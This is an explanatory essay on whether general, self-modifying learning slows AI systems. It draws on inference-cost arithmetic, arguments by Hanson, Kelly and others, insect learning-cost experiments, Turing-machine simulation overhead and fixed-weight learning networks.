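# Does General Intelligence Cost Speed? The Computing Cost of Flexible, Self-Modifying Learning in AI

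## What speed, generality and learning mean in a computing system

Computers do narrow tasks much faster than people. A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers in a fraction of a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second using 480 custom chess chips. Neither machine could learn a new task. The human brain is slow by comparison, since neurons in its cortex typically fire only a few times a second, but a person can learn chess, bookkeeping and Portuguese. The question is how much of the calculator's speed, if any, a machine would lose by gaining the brain's flexibility.

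The economist Robin Hanson raised a version of this question on a mailing list within days of Kasparov's defeat. In *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, Hanson (1997) observed that a "relatively focused and non-general system" had once again reached an AI milestone. He argued that more general software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. He assumed that software as general as a person would arrive one day, and asked how long these drawbacks would delay it. Programmers in 1997 still expected to write out a machine's common sense by hand. Systems that learn from data have since removed much of that labour, but the effect of generality on execution speed is still disputed.

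How slow people are depends on what is measured. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that human behaviour of every kind, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, carries about 10 bits a second (one bit settles one yes-or-no choice). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes that figure as contested and puts speech at about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. Both rates are very low by the standards of electronics.

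Forecasters care about speed because a mind no better than a human's would matter a great deal if it ran much faster. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the usual calculation. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so even if reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, a forty-year career would take about a day and a half. The calculation covers passing signals but not changing connections, which is a large part of how a brain learns. The supplement acknowledges that the simplest machine of this type, with its rules fixed in circuitry, "can't learn".

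### What counts as general

People use "general intelligence" for at least three properties, and real systems often have one without the others. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do without learning anything new. Learning capacity is its ability to acquire skills or knowledge it did not have when it was deployed. Self-modification means that the system changes its own code, the procedure by which it learns, or the numbers that determine its behaviour.

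A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever its user flags a message has some ability to learn and modifies itself in a small way, but it has almost no breadth. Deep Blue changed between games of the 1997 match, but only because the rules let IBM's developers alter the program. An assistant that keeps notes in a file and consults them later can learn without any change to its code or its network. Self-modification may therefore require computation that learning doesn't, and learning may require computation that breadth doesn't.

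Researchers disagree about which of these properties is central to intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and treats skill as merely the output of that process. By this standard, a machine that knew everything but could not learn would score badly. Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, argues that a language model with its internal numbers fixed can still be intelligent in a domain where it reliably produces correct answers, although it "is clearly incapable of learning". That last claim is too strong, since such a model can pick up a rule from examples in its input and use it while they remain there. But Ng's distinction between what an agent can do at one moment and how well it adapts to new demands is the one that matters for speed.

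*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two models on ten abilities worth ten points each, with long-term storage of new information and speed on simple tasks as separate abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored a total of 27 points, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new information and three for speed. The scores are coarse and newer models have overtaken both, but the results show that breadth grew a great deal while learning capacity, as this test defined it, did not improve.

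### What counts as fast

Speed can refer to three different measures. Serial speed, or latency, is how long a system takes to finish one chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last. Throughput is how much work the system finishes per second across all the tasks it runs in parallel. Resource use per task is the amount of computation, electricity or money that one task uses.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Suppose a cake takes two hours because mixing, baking, cooling and icing must happen in order. An oven that holds forty cakes raises throughput and lowers the cost of each cake, since one firing heats them all, but no customer gets a cake sooner. The first customer of the morning may even get one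 later, because the baker has to mix the other thirty-nine before firing the oven. A customer in a hurry can pay for a firing with a single cake in the oven, which costs more per cake but takes less time.

A large amount of work also doesn't have to mean a long wait if the work can be shared. If a wedding cake needs two hundred sugar flowers, one assistant might spend days on them, while twenty assistants could finish in an afternoon for about the same labour bill. Extra work lengthens the wait only when it has to be done in sequence or when there are too few workers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the converse example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

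A claim that generality "costs speed" can therefore mean several things. If learning makes each task take ten times as much computation but the extra work can run in parallel, an owner who can afford enough hardware still gets the answer just as fast. Buying more hardware helps much less if learning adds steps that must run one after another.

### The arithmetic of running and training a network

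Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behaviour. An input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, sums the products, and passes the results to the next layer. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network to an output, with the weights unchanged.

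A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 500 tokens ordinarily takes 500 forward passes in a row. The tokens of a question are all available from the start, so the machine can process them together.

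A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to process a token. Training takes about 6N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives both estimates.

The larger figure comes from how a network learns. During training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text, and the software measures the error. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input, calculating how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open language model for computer code, explains that this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because every layer needs one calculation for its weights and another for its inputs, and the layer before it needs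 the second result to continue the pass. The forward pass's 2N and the backward pass's 4N add up to 6N.

Take a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards:

- Running it takes about 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations per token.
- Training it takes about 6 × 8 billion = 48 billion operations per token.

If the model kept learning from every token it processed in use, using its original training method, its arithmetic would roughly triple. This increase is a first estimate of the learning overhead, the extra time or computation a system spends because it learns as well as acts.

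Triple the arithmetic is only a first estimate for a system that learns as it runs. Changing the weights takes extra work, which training normally spreads over a large batch of tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the ratio of backward to forward computation at two to one for large batches but three to one for small ones. A system that updated itself after every token would therefore do about four times the arithmetic of one that only ran. The 2N rule also omits most of the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, that omitted work equals the rest once the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For a width of 4,096, this happens at about 49,000 tokens. But methods that update only some of the weights, or update them only occasionally,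 can require much less than triple the arithmetic.

### How memory limits serial speed

Tripling a model's arithmetic does not necessarily triple the wait, because users are often waiting for the chip to read the model's weights from memory, which it must do for each new token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second and reads up to 2,039 gigabytes a second from memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes. Reading the weights once takes about 7.8 milliseconds, while the 16 billion operations for one token take about 0.05 milliseconds. Memory speed therefore limits a single user to at most about 127 tokens a second, although the chip could do the arithmetic for more than 19,000.

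The imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the simplest case, one chip and short texts, into a formula:

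time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the number of operations the chip performs per second and b the number of requests it serves together. The first term is the time for reading weights and the second the time for arithmetic. Only the second grows with b, so companies use batching to serve many users in one pass through the same weights. On an A100 with two-byte weights, the terms become equal at about 153 requests. Up to that number, in this idealised case, additional users need almost no extra chip time and slow nobody down.

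In practice, batching slows each user down, because the chip must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each user's text. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, calculates the effect for a model with 13 billion weights on eight of Google's chips, assuming a compact version of that store. One user alone could get 240 tokens a second. With 64 users, the system produces about 3,757 tokens a second in total, but each user gets only about 59. Throughput rises almost 16-fold, while serial speed falls to about a quarter.

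Splitting the weights over several chips shortens the wait because each chip reads only part of them. But the chips must exchange partial results at every layer, and this delay grows with the number of chips. Using a somewhat fuller version of the model, Erdil finds that a network of 8 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 chips would reach its highest speed, 966 tokens a second, on about 11 chips, and that adding more would slow it down. Real systems run below such limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured an H100 serving one user and found that it reached 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, mainly because the host computer took time to launch each small piece of work.

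For one user on an A100, the tripled arithmetic of a system that learns adds little delay, because 48 billion operations take about 0.15 milliseconds while reading the weights takes 7.8. Moving the weights adds much more. A system that revised every weight after every token would have to read them for the forward pass, read them again for the backward pass and write the new values back, which would take roughly 24 milliseconds per token even if the learning method stored nothing else. Batching would also be less effective, because it depends on users sharing one set of weights, and a chip that kept a differently trained copy for each user would have to load every copy separately. For a single user, though, 24 milliseconds per token is still about 42 tokens a second, roughly four times the human reading speed of 10 tokens a second given in Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*.

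## The case that general intelligence costs speed

Hanson gave no figures for his 1997 claim that generality "costs in speed of execution", but the economic argument he built on it works even if the slowdown is modest. If general software is slower and more expensive than narrow software, employers have little reason to buy it while people can do the general part of the work. Hanson observed that people already have more generality than their jobs use, since many spend all day on one narrow task and wish they could do something else. He imagined computers taking the routine tasks while people kept the most general reasoning. The boundary between the two might then move slowly, because people would also get better at general work, including programming computers. If they also learned to speed up their own brains soon enough, AI might never displace them from general work.

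Hanson did not explain why generality should slow a program down. Later writers have proposed mechanisms, but most were thinking about quality or cost rather than speed.

### What a specialist can leave out

A narrow program has fewer possibilities to check. Suppose a planner must choose ten actions in a row. With ten options at every step, there are 10 billion possible plans. A specialized planner that considers only two options at each step, because the others never make sense, has 1,024 plans to check, nearly ten million times fewer. Each further step multiplies that ratio by five.

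Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, rely partly on this effect in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They note that standard planning problems become intractable in the worst case, so broad generality "has no reason to be computationally cheap". A specialised agent can avoid the worst case by restricting the situations, goals and actions it handles.

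This mechanism could slow a general system greatly, because the extra work can grow exponentially. But a general system need not search everything every time. Someone playing chess thinks about chess moves and ignores what they know about bookkeeping. A machine that recognised the type of problem would need extra time only for that step, and would then search as narrowly as a specialist. People face the same exponential growth, so it does not by itself reduce a machine's lead over them. The argument is most persuasive for unfamiliar problems, where the system does not yet know what it can ignore.

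Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem, and restate it in terms of energy. If a fixed supply of energy is spread over more tasks, each task gets less, and its share approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. Training one network on two tasks can also make it worse at each, if the tasks compete for space in the network or push the same weights in opposite directions. Researchers call this negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system that also had to fold laundry would fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it contained specialised parts.

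That exception matters because many large networks already send each input to a subset of their weights. The authors describe this as an admission that specialisation wins, but to its user such a network is still one general system, and it avoids much of the extra computation. The limit of infinitely many tasks also provides little evidence about the long but finite list that a human-level machine would need, and the authors accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure.

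Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument. He said brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The researchers reply that no real brain has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

### From worse performance to slower performance

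Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer, had already turned the trade-off into a general rule. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argued that no design can be the best in every respect, an engineering maxim he applied to minds as well as to everything else that people make or nature grows. "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions," he wrote. On this view, a general mind would resemble a Swiss army knife, adequate at many things and excellent at none. Kelly also doubted that silicon could reproduce human thought in real time.

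Kelly's rule is about how well a mind performs, and he did not conclude that a general mind must be slow. His list of minds that might surpass ours in some way includes one "like a human mind, just faster in answering", which he calls the easiest to imagine. It also includes a fast mind that can change how it thinks.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's technology policy centre, pointed out that one performer can be better than another at everything. For example, every major league centre fielder runs, throws and hits better than the reply's author. Trade-offs apply among designs with the same resources, but a player or machine with more resources can escape them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes language models this way. BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion weights, was more accurate on financial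 tasks than the broader GPT-3, but the later GPT-4 could exceed specialised models in both accuracy and breadth because it was more complex.

This reply weakens Kelly's rule but suggests a better argument about speed. If a general system can match specialists only by being larger, and larger networks take longer to run, then generality makes the system slower rather than worse at the work. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum essay written for a prize competition on the future of AI, argues that a general system would have to pass its work through an enormous network, with "longer lag before it answers" and thousands of times more computation. The essay offers a bet that, given the same data and hardware, a thousand different narrow networks would outperform a single general one on any real business or military objective.

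*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) also lists "longer latency" among the intrinsic drawbacks of generality, along with higher energy and memory use. Neither work measures the delay. Belova and colleagues propose maximising performance in one domain divided by the sum of energy use and a weighted economic cost, with no separate term for time.

Their alternative is a "society" of small expert models. A coordinating model splits up each request, sends the parts to the relevant experts and combines their answers. They argue that developers could approach the breadth of a general intelligence by adding experts. If that is right, breadth need not slow the system much. The user would wait for the coordinator, the slowest expert used and the merging of answers, but not for the hundreds of experts that the request did not involve. The proposal is therefore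 an argument against putting all abilities in one undivided network, and only indirectly an argument against general systems.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, concede more to the other side. They discuss Stein's paradox, a result in statistics about estimating three or more separate quantities. A method that pools all the data has a lower expected error overall than one that estimates each quantity from its own data. This favours general learners, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the result covers only information, not computation, and that the general method "may require significantly more resources" than the specialised ones.

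They do not say how much more. Their other arguments are that large models are easier to attack, that engineers can test separate modules more thoroughly, and that division of labour raises output. Their definition of a specialised system also does not require it to be fast. They count a system as specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few things, however complex it is inside. A program that only recommended videos would qualify even if it had trillions of weights.

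### Whether thought uses up the hardware's speed

Another argument starts from the size of the brain. In January 2014 a user of the forum LessWrong claimed in a thread called *The first AI probably won't be very smart* that the first AIs to reach human level "are not likely to be fast thinkers". The brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections, so a computer would struggle to keep up with it without some shortcut to intelligence. The user cited a supercomputer that took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, 2,400 times slower than a person.

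Another participant argued more generally that a computer's speed will probably be "already fully tapped" by the time it reaches human-level intelligence. On this view, thinking would use up the speed that gives a calculator its advantage, leaving none for the billions of self-modifications per second that people imagine.

Participants disputed the numbers in several replies. One assumed that chips would continue to double in speed every 18 months, so a machine thinking at human speed would soon think twice as fast. At that rate, a machine 2,400 times too slow would catch up in about 17 years. The original poster, who expected the first human-level AI to run about 100 times slower than a person, answered that new chips were getting more cores, not faster ones. Others replied that the brain does a huge number of things in parallel, so a brainlike machine needed more cores.

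The most damaging reply was that simulating a brain takes much more processing than running the brain's own algorithms directly. The 2,400-fold slowdown came from imitating neurons in detail, which a thinking machine may not need to do. The original poster called this a bold claim because nobody knew what the brain's algorithms were, which was a reasonable answer in 2014. Developers have since built language models that have very broad abilities and do not simulate a brain, so at least some general intelligence is possible without that extra processing.

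### The full argument

None of these writers sets out a complete argument that a general machine would lose its speed advantage over people. Their claims can be combined into one:

1. Machines outpace people today because each machine does a narrow job.
2. A generally intelligent machine also needs machinery for learning, and perhaps for changing itself.
3. The machine cannot take its next step of thought until this machinery has finished. Learning lies on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another.
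4. The time that learning takes grows at least as fast as the machine's raw speed advantage.

If all four premises are true, a generally intelligent machine thinks little or no faster than a person.

The claim that narrow systems are faster has the most support. Hanson, Belova and colleagues, and the forum essay on narrow AI all state it. Kelly says that narrow systems perform better, as do Goldfeder and colleagues, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that they may need fewer resources. These three sources only imply that general systems are slower.

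Goldfeder and colleagues state the need for learning most clearly, but they do not treat it as a burden. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They object to breadth, but want as much learning capacity as possible. The forum essay on narrow AI also defines its general machine as one that can add to its skills without limit. Hanson, by contrast, was writing about knowledge that programmers would enter by hand. The opening post of the 2014 thread mentions self-modification only to doubt that it would come easily, since people can buy a copy of their own DNA sequence without being able to improve themselves.

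This group's argument depends on the premise that every step of thought must wait for learning, which its members imply but never argue for. Some thinking does work this way. A person solving an unfamiliar puzzle may discover a rule on one attempt and need it for the next, so the attempts can't be made at the same time. A language model that rewrote all its weights after every token would have to finish each update before producing the next token, whatever the task. But much skilled work, such as translating a routine letter, uses what the worker already knows.

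The claim that the computing requirement cancels the whole advantage has the least support. Only the 2014 thread comes close to making it, and that thread is about the computing needed to think at a human level, with or without learning.

### How large the overhead would have to be

A little algebra shows how much work the last premise has to do. Suppose a machine that never learns does a task S times faster than a person. Now let learning slow down a fraction f of the machine's work by a factor of k. The remaining work, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the affected part takes k times as long. The machine's total time grows by a factor of (1 − f) + f × k, so its remaining advantage is:

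net advantage = S ÷ ((1 − f) + f × k)

A machine that works 50 times faster than a person would finish a task that takes the person an hour in 72 seconds. If learning tripled the time for a fifth of the work, the machine would need about 101 seconds, which is still about 36 times faster than the person.

The advantage disappears when the net figure falls to 1. Solving for k gives the break-even condition:

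k = 1 + (S − 1) ÷ f

If S is 50 and f is 0.2, learning would have to slow the affected work by a factor of 246. The table gives other cases, including the 10,000-fold advantage that some forecasters derive from the speed of transistors.

| Raw advantage (S) | Share of work slowed (f) | Net advantage if learning triples the time (k = 3) | Slowdown that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 36 | 246 |
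| 50 | 50% | 25 | 99 |
| 50 | 100% | 17 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 7,143 | 49,996 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 19,999 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 3,333 | 10,000 |

A threefold slowdown is a reasonable starting estimate, because training a network takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it. If that slowdown applied to everything the machine did, it would lose two-thirds of its speed advantage but still be much faster than a person. The comparison is fair to people because the hour a person spends on the task already includes any time spent learning.

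A constant overhead matters less as hardware improves. A chip that runs ten times faster normally speeds up learning as well as acting, so S rises from 50 to 500 while k stays at 3, and the break-even slowdown rises from 246 to 2,496. The advantage will therefore disappear only if the overhead is already enormous or grows as the machine becomes more general.

Growth of that kind is possible, and its rate matters a lot. Suppose the affected work initially takes one second and each new skill adds a hundredth of a second. The machine would need 24,500 skills before it lost a 50-fold advantage. If the time instead doubled with every ten skills, about 80 would be enough. The time might grow steeply if the machine had to check each new lesson against everything it already knew, or if negative transfer forced it to retrain old skills whenever it learned a new one. The case for a large slowdown is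 strongest here in principle, but none of its supporters estimates the rate of growth.

The formula counts only learning that delays the system's answers. A company could use one copy of a system to answer questions during the day while a second copy trained on the records, then switch to the retrained copy the next morning. This would take more hardware and electricity but would not delay answers. Moving only part of the learning elsewhere would also help. If the slowdown were the full 246 times but nine-tenths of the extra work ran on other machines or in idle hours, the system would still be about 8 times faster than a person.

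Postponing learning hardly affects a customer-service system that can learn about a new product overnight, but it seriously hinders a puzzle solver that needs each discovery for its next attempt. The case for a large loss of speed is therefore best limited to long, unfamiliar problems in which a machine must repeatedly learn something lasting before it can continue.

### What learning costs animals

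Biology offers relevant evidence because animals have long had to learn with limited energy. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the ecological principle that a generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but the ideal combination for none. Experiments on insects test the burden of learning more directly. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the burden of having the ability to learn, such as maintaining extra neural tissue, from the burden of using it.

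Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured the cost of using the ability to learn. They compared five lines of fruit flies bred for 57 generations to learn well with five ordinary lines that showed almost no learning on the same task. Over 24 days, they repeatedly gave the flies a choice of orange or pineapple jelly to lay their eggs on. They put bitter quinine in the pineapple one day and in the orange the next, so a fly that learned had to keep reversing what it had learned. Other flies from the same lines were never exposed to quinine.

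From about the twelfth day, the good learners that had to keep learning laid progressively fewer eggs than their untrained relatives. The ordinary lines tasted the same quinine and showed no such decline, so the stress of the bitter taste does not explain the result. Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning used up energy, but also that conflicting memories may have built up and disturbed the flies' choice of where to lay.

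Merely being able to learn well seems to have a drawback too. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for better learning lived 15% shorter lives on average. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, although this difference disappeared with age.

Forming long-term memories takes energy. Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017) observed in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* that flies doubled their sugar intake early in the process. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* reports that when researchers trained flies and then took away their food, the flies that had formed long-term memories died about 20% sooner than the others.

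The drawbacks are not always so clear. Liefting and colleagues bred parasitic wasps for quick learning, and in ten generations raised their average score on a colour-memory test from 23 to 34, where 0 means no learning and 100 a perfect preference. The wasps' brains did not get larger. The selected wasps died slightly earlier than unselected ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that such modest trade-offs do not determine how large the drawbacks of fast learning are. Sometimes a drawback comes with a benefit. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, describes guppies bred for large brains that did better on a number task and tended to have fewer offspring, but survived better among predators.

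These experiments make it likely that learning uses resources an animal could have spent on something else, and a machine's owner will face a similar choice. They do not show that learning slows thought, because the researchers measured egg laying, lifespan and sugar intake, not how fast trained and untrained animals react. Unlike a hungry fly, a company can buy more of what it needs, such as electricity and chips. Breeding for one trait can also change others through shared genes, and computers have no obvious equivalent. The effects are also small, at 15% or 20% of a lifespan or a temporary doubling of food intake. Although they are not measures of delay, they don't suggest an overhead of 50 or 246 times.

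Flies can also do without the kind of learning that takes the most resources. According to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant experiences, and flies have a second form of memory that takes far fewer resources and typically fades within four days. When researchers forced starving flies to form long-term memories anyway, the flies' lives were 30% shorter. A fly that has stopped forming long-term memories still walks, feeds and avoids danger, so it does not have to wait for a lasting memory to form before it acts.

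## The case that fast fixed hardware can run a general learner

The opposing view is that flexibility belongs to the software. A processor's circuits are fixed, but the contents of its memory can change, and anything a machine learns can be stored there. A learning machine would then keep the full speed of its circuits, and learning would slow it down only through the extra instructions it requires.

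In a February 1947 lecture, which appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Alan Turing described a computer that could change its own instructions without being rewired. He was designing the Automatic Computing Engine, an early electronic computer that he expected to do the work of about 10,000 people calculating by hand. Engineers set up earlier machines, such as the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, with plugs and switches, so a new task meant rewiring. Turing's machine would hold its instructions in memory, where a program could alter them like any other data. He said that after the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have changed "out of all recognition" while it still did worthwhile calculations. It might even produce the results its makers first wanted, but much more efficiently.

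In Turing's example, self-modification makes the machine faster, but he had no method for achieving this. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he admitted that the ability to alter its own instructions "does not get us very far". Overwriting an instruction takes an instant, but someone or something must first work out which new instruction would be better.

### What it costs one machine to imitate another

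The theory behind the lecture dates from 1936, when Turing described the imaginary computer now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each with room for one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step, the machine looks up the symbol under the head and its current internal state in a fixed table, which specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next.

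Turing showed that a single Turing machine with a fixed table of rules can imitate all the others. This universal machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps one by one. Without changing its own table, it can imitate a program that learns or rewrites itself, because the program is on the tape, where the head can change it.

Turing's result sets no limit on how long the imitation takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a function as computable if some set of instructions produces it "regardless of the amount of time it takes". Speed depends on the simulation overhead, the factor by which a general machine is slower than a machine built for the one process it imitates.

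Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that this overhead can be small. They asked how quickly a two-tape machine could do the work of a machine with any number of tapes, each with its own head. This is difficult because the original machine's heads move to different positions, while the two-tape machine has a single head for all the stored symbols. Their two-tape machine keeps the contents of all the tapes side by side on one tape and slides the symbols along so that the ones it needs next are always in one "home" column. It uses its second tape as scratch space for the sliding.

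If the imitator slid everything at every step, t steps of the original machine could take about t² steps. Hennie and Stearns avoided this by leaving slack. On either side of the home column are storage areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, each of which can be empty, normally full or doubly full. Most moves disturb only the nearest areas. A rearrangement that reaches the i-th area takes time proportional to 2^i, but the machine needs one at most about once in every 2^i ÷ 4 steps. Each size of rearrangement therefore adds roughly the same total work, and the number of sizes is only about the logarithm of t:

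imitation time ≤ a × t × log₂ t

The constant a grows with the number of tapes on the original machine. The table uses a = 1 and compares the result with the squared time that a one-tape imitator sometimes needs.

| Steps of the original machine | Steps with two tapes (t log₂ t) | Steps with one tape, worst case (t²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 1 billion billion |
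| 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 1 trillion trillion |

Suppose all these machines take a billion steps a second. A billion-step calculation would take the original machine one second and the two-tape imitator 30 seconds, but it could take the one-tape imitator almost 32 years. The constant a can matter more than the logarithm. If a were 100, the 30 seconds would become 50 minutes.

Hennie and Stearns designed a separate two-tape machine for each machine they wanted to imitate, so their imitator is not universal. The same layout works for a universal machine with a few extra tapes, one of which holds the imitated machine's table. The constant then also depends on how many symbols and states the imitated machine has. Extremely simple universal machines are slower. For forty years, nobody knew whether the smallest ones could imitate other machines efficiently, and the best known overhead grew exponentially.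 Woods and Neary proved that the time grows only as a polynomial, meaning some fixed power of t.

A processor can fetch a value from any address directly, so real computers don't have to slide symbols along a tape. An interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time, typically runs a roughly constant number of its own instructions for each one. If that number is 30, a one-second program takes 30 seconds, whether or not it learns. A learning program written for the processor it runs on needs no interpreter.

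Sorting a list shows how much generality can slow an ordinary program. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay about the limits that computing theory places on AI, notes that a method able to sort anything with an order needs about n × log n comparisons for n items, while a method that works only on numbers or strings can take time roughly proportional to n. For a million items, the general method needs about 20 million comparisons, so it is perhaps ten times slower. The essay also mentions compilers that recover some of the lost speed by tracking which inputs a general program receives and specialising it for them as it runs.

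### Kelly's objection about real time

Kelly thinks this reasoning misuses the theory. In his essay on The Technium, he accepts that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time, but says no real computer has either. He argues that two systems on very different hardware "won't be equivalent in real time". He concludes that equivalent thinking requires equivalent material, and that a very human-like mind would need something like living tissue.

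Kelly's premise is correct, and even people who expect powerful AI accept it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, which could perhaps work out human civilisation, though no such ant will ever exist. But Kelly's conclusion requires the overhead to be large, and he gives no figure for it. Under the Hennie and Stearns bound, with the constant set to 1, imitating a billion-step process slows it down 30-fold. On hardware a thousand times faster than the original, the imitation would still finish about 33 times sooner.

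Kelly's case is stronger when the system being simulated does many things at once. The bound applies to machines with a fixed, usually small, number of heads, whereas the brain has about 86 billion neurons working in parallel. Suppose a simulation updates each neuron 100 times per simulated second, and a single processor can make a billion updates a second. Even if each update took only one operation, the processor would need 8,600 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, to reproduce one second of brain activity. With 8,600 processors the simulation would run in real time, and with 8.6 million it would run a thousand times faster, if they lost no time exchanging signals. In practice they would lose some, which could be a serious obstacle, but this is a reason to build parallel machines, not to build them from living tissue.

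### Networks that learn without changing their weights

A universal machine can run a learning program, but most AI systems are neural networks, which usually learn by changing their weights. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990), Cotter and Conwell proved that, for most of the networks and learning methods then in use, a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the behaviour of a network that learns by changing its weights. In a recurrent network, some signals loop back and become inputs to the next step. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learned through backpropagation (training with a backward pass). In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), they described the converted network as suitable for chips or optical hardware.

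Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the conversion for a network with one connection. Normally the connection multiplies its input by a weight, and a learning rule calculates a new weight from the old one, the input, the output and the error. The designer makes three changes:

1. A signal circulating in a loop carries the value that the weight used to have.
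2. A small network with fixed weights calculates the learning rule and sends the updated value back into the loop.
3. A unit that multiplies two signals together replaces the original connection.

Suppose the circulating value is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 1. If the correct answer is 1.4, the error is 0.4. A simple rule adds a tenth of the error times the input, which is 0.08, and the circulating value becomes 0.58. The same input would now give 1.16, which is closer to 1.4. The network has learned, although every physical weight is unchanged. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, compare the loops to short-term memory, while the weights hold the method of learning.

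Learning on fixed hardware takes a larger network. In *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, Younger and Redd (2010) used 29 neurons and 100 connections to build a network that could learn any function a single adjustable connection can produce. It learned a new function in about 13 steps on average, which they describe as very comparable to ordinary backpropagation. A computer that handled the connections one by one would take perhaps a hundred times longer per step. If the hardware ran all the connections at once, the delay would mainly be the time the signal takes to cross four layers.

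Younger and Redd wanted fixed weights because their hardware could not change weights quickly. In their optical design, laser beams carry the signals, and each spot on a screen or film sets a weight by how much it dims the light. The lasers can change up to 10 billion times a second, but most of the adjustable screens can change only about a thousand times. Moving the learning into the light signals avoids waiting for the screen, and even works with 35 mm film, which cannot change. Their experiments did not show the promised speed, because light did only the multiplications and software did the rest. They do show that slow or unchangeable weights need not prevent fast learning.

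The 1990 theorem showed that suitable weights exist but gave no way to find them, and the early designers assembled their networks piece by piece. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used training to find the weights instead. They gave a recurrent network many sequences of examples, with each sequence drawn from a different mathematical function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the current answer. Memorising any single function didn't help because the function kept changing, so training could reduce the error only by finding weights that let the network work out each new function from its examples.

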